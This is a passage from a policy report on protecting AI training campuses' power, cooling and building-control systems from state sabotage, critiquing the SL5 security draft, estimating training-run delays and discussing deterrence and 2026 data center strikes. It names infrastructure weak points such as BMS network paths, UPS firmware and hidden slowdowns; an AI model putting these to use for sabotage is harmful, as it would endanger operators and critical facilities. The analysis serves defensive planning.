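How the draft treats a piece of facility equipment therefore depends on where it stands and what it is connected to.

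| Equipment | Is it in a Red Zone? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| CDU beside the racks | Yes | Escorted technicians, no wireless functions, shielded surroundings |
| UPS in a separate electrical room | Only if the builder includes that room | The same protections, or none of them |
| Chillers, cooling towers and generators outdoors | Normally not | No specific protection |
| BMS with a network path to protected information | It has to be | No outside connections |
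| BMS with no such path | It need not be | The air gap does not apply to it |

Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Someone with that clearance must escort a visiting technician continuously, but the escort is there to protect models and may not know what a cooling technician's laptop should be doing. The draft's physical controls do not mention service laptops, though the Air Force bans vendors from connecting them to its control systems. Equipment in a Red Zone must have any wireless functions removed or disabled, but the main protection against a hidden radio is the room's shielding.

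The rule about network paths could discourage operators from isolating the BMS. NVIDIA's response to coolant leaks relies on a link between the server management software and the BMS. If that link gave the BMS a path to protected information, the operator would have to bring the BMS and whatever it communicates with inside the air gap. Cutting the link would be much easier and would protect the models, but the BMS could then stay online, where an intruder might reach the pumps.

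Thiergart and colleagues specify three physical controls in detail, covering escorted access, entry vestibules with interlocking doors, and stray electronic emissions. Their construction rules mention ventilation, power and fire suppression as systems that must not leave gaps where they pass through the Red Zone's walls. The rules also call for dedicated power conditioning to stop an eavesdropper from learning anything from the power line, and steadier power would be a side benefit.

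An appendix lists "shared infrastructure isolation (power, cooling, fire suppression) between distributed Red Zones" as an open question. This could mean preventing signals from passing between zones along a shared cable, which a filter on the cable would do. It could also mean preventing one failure from stopping several zones at once, which might require a separate chiller plant for each zone.

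One of the SL5 draft's protections against theft could make sabotage more damaging. Each Weight Enclave has to fit within a single facility, and the operator may not connect two enclaves by network. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson count fault tolerance among the benefits of training at several sites. A company that followed the draft might have to give up that benefit, and its training would then depend on the power and cooling of one place. The protection against theft may well justify this, but the added dependence strengthens the case for protecting the power and cooling equipment.

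### Whether the supply chain rules reach a chiller

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. Many controls in the catalog have blanks. For example, one requires an organization to inspect certain systems for tampering, but the organization specifies which systems and how often. An overlay can fill in a blank for everyone, but each operator fills in any that the SL5 draft leaves empty.

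Section 3.8 of the draft contains nine supply chain controls. Three cover AI accelerators, the chips used for training. Operators must test a sample before accepting a delivery, and the chips need protection against tampering in use and during manufacture.

The other six are general enough to cover facility equipment, though none of them names it. Under them, operators should assess all suppliers continuously, keep an inventory that ranks them by how critical they are, and find more than one source for critical components. They should also pass security requirements down to subcontractors, keep out counterfeits, and inspect "critical hardware components" before first use and periodically afterwards. The suggested methods include X-rays and electrical testing.

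A UPS manufacturer is a supplier, and the controller in its product is hardware. Whether that controller is critical depends on which threats the operator is worried about. The draft's critical assets are models, AI research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs. A UPS handles none of these, so an operator worried only about theft could rank it near the bottom and still reasonably claim to follow the draft. But keeping those assets available is also one of the draft's aims, and nobody can use a model in a data hall without power, so an operator worried about sabotage would rank the UPS near the top.

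Adding the UPS to the list would subject it to inspections, which might reveal an added radio but probably not altered firmware. The draft's firmware rules are strong but apply to AI accelerators, which must reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed. The draft also requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each network link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It has no such rules for the controllers in a cooling plant.

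Thiergart and colleagues could extend both rules to facility systems by filling in a blank differently. Complying would be harder, because an operator would have to find chillers and UPS units whose controllers check signatures.

### What the inherited controls require

The best defense of the SL5 draft is that it supplements SP 800-53, which has long included controls on power, fire and the conditions in a computer room. An operator that followed the draft would also be expected to use most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

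| Subject | What SP 800-53 asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment and cables | Protection from damage and destruction | A harmful command that the equipment accepts as valid |
| Emergency shutoff | A switch that authorized staff can reach and others cannot misuse | A shutdown through the power system's own software |
| Emergency power | A UPS that allows an orderly shutdown or a move to another supply | An attack on the UPS itself |
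| Fire | Detection and suppression with an independent energy source | A false release of gas |
| Temperature and humidity | Limits chosen by the operator, and monitoring | False sensor readings |
| Water leaks | Working shutoff valves that key staff know about and can reach | An attacker who operates motorized valves remotely |

These are sensible precautions against accidents, and some would also limit sabotage. For example, staff can close a manual valve whether a pipe burst accidentally or was sabotaged. But the controls treat power and cooling as services outside the computer system, and they mostly assume that the machines providing those services work as intended.

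Other parts of SP 800-53 don't make that assumption. They cover passwords, remote maintenance, software integrity and monitoring for intruders, and an operator can apply all of these controls to a BMS by treating it as a system in its own right. If the operator draws the boundary around the servers alone, those controls won't cover the BMS. The main weakness is therefore where the operator chooses to draw the boundary, since the technical rules already exist.

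NIST's OT guide would help an operator make that choice well, but Thiergart and colleagues do not cite it. They plan to build the complete SL5 standard on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department baseline for cloud systems that hold classified information. That will add many controls, but an operator could still apply them all to the servers and leave out the building. Adding a sentence to the next version that names power, cooling and fire controls as part of the protected system would help more than adding another set of controls for the servers.

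### The authors' reasons, and how well they hold up

Thiergart and colleagues took the idea of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. The report's first concern was theft, and its subtitle refers to preventing theft and misuse. It was reasonable to pay little attention to chillers for that purpose, since disabling a chiller doesn't give an attacker a copy of a model.

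The SL5 draft is meant to address sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues write that states have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced AI or to prevent rivals from acquiring it, and the second motive leads directly to sabotage. The draft lets operators choose which SCIF standards to apply, depending on whether they want protection from theft alone or from sabotage too. Choosing the larger set would add little protection for power and cooling, because the SCIF standards were written to protect secrets and the task force has not yet added controls to match the broader threat.

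Thiergart and colleagues also explain that they started with measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and hardware procurement, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This is a good reason to postpone rules on passwords, but a weaker reason to postpone rules on power and cooling. By the task force's own test, facility systems belong in an early version, because separate control cables, pumps with manual switches and plant rooms inside the secure perimeter are much cheaper to include in the original design than to add to a finished building.

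NIST leaves facility controls to a second document because they are a different specialty from its earlier security work on supercomputers, which the draft grew out of. That is reasonable as long as the second document arrives soon. Companies are building campuses now, and any finished before it is published will have power and cooling controls designed without it.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an early 2026 report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models and found that the standards were not designed for that setting. Its executive summary notes that protecting OT becomes more important when the adversary is a state, but the near-term recommendations there concern checkpoints, server management networks, and plans for incidents such as model theft and sabotaged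 training data. The foundation wants operators to give server management networks the highest level of protection, and the same treatment would suit a BMS.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, draws on interviews and meetings with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. The priority ranked most important was a national strategy to deter "theft or sabotage of critical AI assets". None of the ten most important priorities mentions power, cooling or building controls either.

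These documents share contributors. Two of the survey's authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also helped write the RAND report, and the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from three other survey authors. The repeated omission partly reflects the interests of a small group of specialists who began with model theft, so it is poor evidence that several separate teams considered facility sabotage and judged it unimportant.

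### What companies may do without publishing it

AI companies may protect their power and cooling even though the published standards have a gap there. A company may already keep its BMS offline and inspect its UPS controllers. It would have good reason not to announce the details, since an attacker could use them to learn what to avoid.

Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, so the companies know about its open questions. But the draft does not bind any contributor's employer, and Thiergart and colleagues state that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse its contents.

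Claroty found insecure protocols in most data center BMS devices, which is discouraging. But those sites were not isolated AI campuses, and a company willing to pay for an air gap may also pay for better building controls.

Outside testing could give customers and governments some assurance about a site's security. Gekker and colleagues list common specifications for red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a site to find its weaknesses, among the most cost-effective steps. These specifications would include the infrastructure that supports AI systems. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. The idea is still practical, because if the specifications covered chillers, UPS units and building controllers, an operator could report that its site had passed without describing how it protects that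 equipment.

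## How far facility sabotage would set back a training run

How much the gap in the standards matters depends on how long an attack on power or cooling would delay the work. A training run can lose time in four ways. It loses whatever it computed since the last usable checkpoint, stands still during repairs, waits while staff retest the equipment, and may then continue on fewer machines. The total is

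D = L + R + T + (1 − f)W

where *L* is the lost work, *R* the repair time, *T* the retesting time, *W* the number of days at reduced capacity and *f* the fraction of normal speed on those days. Repairs and retesting often overlap, so the sum is a slight overestimate.

### What training runs lose without any sabotage

Ordinary faults often interrupt large training runs. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, notes that Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Bigger clusters fail more often. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures for a cluster of around 100,000 GPUs, where a failure occurs about every 18 minutes and stalls the whole job for about 10 minutes. Such runs commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds per step.

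A sudden power cut would therefore destroy about 17 minutes of work on average. Restarting would take longer. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds just to reconnect to each other. After a full outage, staff would first have to restore power and cooling in stages. Even so, an outage that damaged no equipment would probably delay training at a well-prepared site by a day or less, similar to CME's ten-hour trading halt.

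An attacker might do more harm by making ordinary faults more frequent. Engineers measure their cost with the effective training time ratio, which *LayerCheck* (2026) defines as

ETTR = t_train / (t_train + t_ckpt + t_recovery)

The three terms are the time spent on useful training, saving checkpoints and recovering from failures. With 18 minutes of training between failures and a 10-minute stall after each one, the ratio is 18/28, or 64%, even ignoring checkpoints and repeated work. If sabotage made failures twice as frequent, the ratio would drop to 9/19, or 47%, and the run would take 36% longer. But if the software could recover in one minute, the same doubling would lengthen the run by only about 5%. Developers are working on faster recovery to save money, and it would also reduce the delay this kind of attack could cause.

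### Three delays worked out

If an attack disabled a quarter of a campus for 40 days, the run would continue at 75% of normal speed and lose 10 days of full-speed work (0.25 × 40), assuming the software can run on the remaining machines. If the software needs all the machines, the run would stop until engineers reconfigured it.

A hidden slowdown of 5% stretches a 100-day run to 100/0.95, or about 105 days. An attacker may not have to slow every chip, because in most large runs the chips exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest. For the same reason, operators already look for slow machines. If they found and fixed the problem after 20 days, the attack would have delayed the run by one day.

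The third case is the loss of a whole campus with 60 days of training left. If the company moves the run to a site half as fast, the remaining work takes 120 days, so the delay is 60 days plus the time to move. More generally, the delay is

m + r(1/s − 1)

where *m* is the time to move, *r* the full-speed days of work left and *s* the new site's speed as a fraction of the old one's. The table assumes a two-week move.

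| Work left | Speed of the new site | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Half | 74 days |
| 60 days | 80% | 29 days |
| 60 days | The same | 14 days |
| 10 days | Half | 24 days |

In the first row, the company should wait for repairs if they would take no more than 74 days. If they would take six months, moving the training run saves more than three months.

Slow sabotage could also lose much more than 17 minutes of work. Chips that run on unstable power occasionally miscalculate without stopping, and staff who discovered three weeks of interference might no longer trust the checkpoints from those weeks. Going back to the last checkpoint they trusted would erase 21 days of training. They could reduce this loss by testing the later checkpoints for damage, since the interference may not have harmed any of them.

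### Replacing transformers, switchgear, turbines and chillers

Repair time is the hardest of the four terms to estimate, and potentially the largest. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for their consultancy Gladstone AI, that many critical data center components were on multi-year back-order. Demand has given manufacturers little chance to catch up since. But the wait for a new order is a poor guide to how long an outage would last, because a campus that loses a machine has other ways to restore the lost capacity.

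| Equipment | Why a new one takes long | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main transformer | Manufacturers build it to order, and it can weigh 250 tons | A spare on site, or a compatible unit from a utility |
| Switchgear | It has to match the site's layout and protective relays | A parallel section, or cabinets meant for the next hall |
| Gas turbine | Many AI developers are ordering from a few manufacturers | Rented or refurbished turbines, or a grid connection |
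| Chiller | The largest units are built for a particular plant | Rented chillers, such as those CyrusOne brought to Aurora |

A campus still under construction could replace damaged equipment sooner, because equipment for its next halls may already be on site. The main transformer is the hardest item to replace, since few companies keep a spare that large and a replacement has to match the site's voltages.

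The attacker's country may also make the replacement parts. Harris and Harris expect that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers would "lengthen mysteriously" if China wanted the parts for its own data centers. China could also delay deliveries to prolong an outage, without any further sabotage. US restrictions on foreign grid equipment could further limit the choice of suppliers. But Harris and Harris say the US government could use special authorities to cut waiting times considerably, and it would have a strong reason to do so for a campus it considered vital.

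### Gladstone AI's $20,000 attack

The most quoted estimate of a long outage also comes from Harris and Harris, who toured an AI data center with former special forces soldiers in November 2024. One soldier judged that a strike able to destroy a key component could cost under $20,000. When they asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get back online, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." From these answers they concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months.

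Gladstone AI's sources asked it not to name the component or the technique, so outsiders cannot check whether the attack would work. The public version of the report contains two spoken estimates about one site and no test of the attack. The soldier's figure assumed he had certain parts, and it may leave out the cost of planning and reconnaissance. The security lead knew the site, but the people who order its equipment might have given a different answer. Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI security, so it benefits from concern about the subject.

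The repair time is believable if the component is one of those on multi-year back-order. The cost is harder to judge, though a state probably wouldn't need much money to break one exposed machine. Perrigo adds in TIME's article on the findings, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that Harris and Harris had learned of a real attack on a component at a similar data center, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. They gave no place or date, so the claim is hard to assess.

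The claim is less alarming for an isolated campus because Harris and Harris discuss the attack under physical security and treat compromised components separately, so it provides no evidence about implants. They also report that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Six months offline would not necessarily delay a training run by six months. In the earlier example, a company with a second site half as fast would lose 74 days.

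Harris and Harris are less careful about supply chains when they say that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics. The public evidence for this, which concerns a transformer that went to Sandia, is disputed.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In its account, a state that built superintelligence first could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all, so rivals would disable such a project before it finished. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead.

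Hendrycks and colleagues arrange possible attacks on a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. Covert sabotage, such as making GPUs fail more often, is next, followed by visible cyberattacks, for which they name data center cooling systems and nearby power plants as targets. Missile strikes are higher still, though they consider these probably unnecessary. Facility sabotage could count as covert sabotage if it quietly slows the servers, or as a visible cyberattack if it stops them.

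The delays calculated above weaken this argument. A one-day outage would deter nobody, and a company with spare computing power could recover even from the loss of a campus. The attacker would have to hit several sites at about the same time and repeat the attack after each recovery, while the victim looked for the flaw that allowed the first one. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that spare computing power is scarce and that two months might decide a close race. They also don't rely on facility sabotage alone, since an attacker could corrupt the training itself or escalate. Facility sabotage looks like a weak deterrent against a project with several large sites and a stronger one against a project that depends on a single campus.

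Secrecy causes another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but if a state revealed an implant, the victim could remove it. The state could instead let rivals know that it can plant them, as the exposure of Volt Typhoon has done for China, without saying where they are, but a government eager to win might discount this vaguer threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues also see an advantage in attacks that leave few signs of intrusion, because these cause little diplomatic trouble. But if a company blames the damage on faulty pumps, it won't learn that anyone objects to its project. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because data centers have accidental fires and power failures every year, and during a crisis a government might take one for an attack and retaliate. Harris and Harris want defenses good enough to make any successful attack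 traceable, so that the threat of retaliation is credible. This would discourage sabotage generally, including the kind MAIM depends on.

Escalation is hard to control because a cyberattack on facility equipment can have the same result as a bomb. A government that had just lost its turbines might not care that the attacker hacked the controllers instead of firing missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be ballistic attack, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

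Hendrycks and colleagues propose preserving the balance partly through agreements not to fortify the largest data centers. They argue that building underground would take three to five times as long and still leave a site open to insiders and hackers. Hardwired trips and manual valves are far cheaper than a bunker, and an operator needs them to guard against accidents anyway. A company seems very unlikely to leave them out to reassure a foreign government.

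### The 2026 strikes on data centers

This debate had almost no cases to draw on until 2026, when Iran and Ukraine openly attacked data centers with drones. On March 1, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Six months later, AWS was still replacing equipment and had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had long since resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

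In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six main data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, within four days. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center by regularly switching one off as a drill and moving its load to the other five. With two sites shut and a third damaged, the company ran out of spare capacity, according to an analyst Meduza cites.

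Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). But full repairs to the buildings could take up to six months, according to Kommersant, as cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* gives a similar estimate for the delivery of replacement equipment alone.

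The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers are the closest thing to a test of how a strike affects AI training. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) expected smoke to have seriously damaged all three of the company's supercomputers, and thought cleaning could take months and replacing the NVIDIA chips could take years. Eleven days after that article, Yandex said the machines were unharmed and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex had reason to play down the damage, but moving ruined computers would make little sense.

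If Yandex's account is accurate, the servers survived and their buildings were the bottleneck. The cooling accidents suggest the same would be true after sabotage. Moving Yandex's servers was probably easier than moving those of an AI campus would be. Yandex's three machines work independently, so it could put them in different places, and the more powerful of the two at Sasovo ranked only 19th in the world in 2021. A modern campus has far more chips, and few other buildings have the power and liquid cooling to take them, so its owner would more likely move the checkpoint and leave the servers where they were.

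Hidden sabotage would usually do less damage than a drone strike, because the walls, cables and servers would survive. Recovery should be quicker, unless the broken part is the one that takes longest to replace. But the victim of a drone strike knows at once what happened and can start repairs. Staff dealing with sabotaged controllers have to work out that it was an attack, find every unit with the same flaw, and make sure the replacements don't share it. At the Polish heating plant, the investigation took far longer than the repairs. A cautious AI company might restart before its investigation was complete, but it would risk a second attack through the same route.

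War also lengthened the repairs in Russia and the Gulf. Sanctions make equipment harder for Russia to buy, and operators are reluctant to rebuild a site that may be hit again. A US campus sabotaged in peacetime would face neither problem, but it might face both if the sabotage came at the start of a conflict with China.

The strikes offer little evidence that deterrence works. Kyiv described its attacks as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), so the vulnerability of Russia's own sites had not stopped Moscow from attacking. But the two countries were already at war, and neither was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence. The strikes are therefore better evidence about whether states will attack data centers than about whether the threat of attack would restrain an AI race in peacetime.

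### Spares, second sites and off-site checkpoints

Spare parts shorten recovery most where the failure of a single machine can stop the site and a replacement takes longest to arrive, so a spare main transformer is more useful than a tenth spare pump. Controllers are cheap enough that the operator can keep many spares, already loaded with a checked copy of their programs. The operator should store them unplugged so that an intruder cannot reach them. The American Security Project describes fully fault-tolerant sites that duplicate everything, including the AI hardware. Duplicating that hardware would roughly double a training campus's largest expense, and the second set of servers would be more useful elsewhere.

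A second site protects against the loss of a whole campus only if it has spare capacity. American Security Project says demand for AI computing exceeds supply and that about 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. A company whose campus failed might therefore find nothing large enough to rent. Its most realistic reserve is its own servers elsewhere, including those that answer customers' questions. The company would have to decide in advance which services to cut. Yandex's experience also suggests planning for the loss of more than one site, since an attacker who knows of a flaw in equipment the sites share could exploit it at all of them.

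The second site also has to be secure enough to hold the model. The company should rehearse the move, because routine tests of a backup site can miss serious faults, as the two banks in Singapore discovered. A useful rehearsal would load a recent checkpoint at the second site and train from it for a few hours.

Off-site checkpoints are the cheapest of these measures. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. A training checkpoint stores the model's weights and the running averages that guide each update. At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 to 16 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. An isolated campus could send out encrypted drives by courier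 once a day and keep the key in a different place. If the campus burned down, the run would lose about a day's work at most, and half a day on average.
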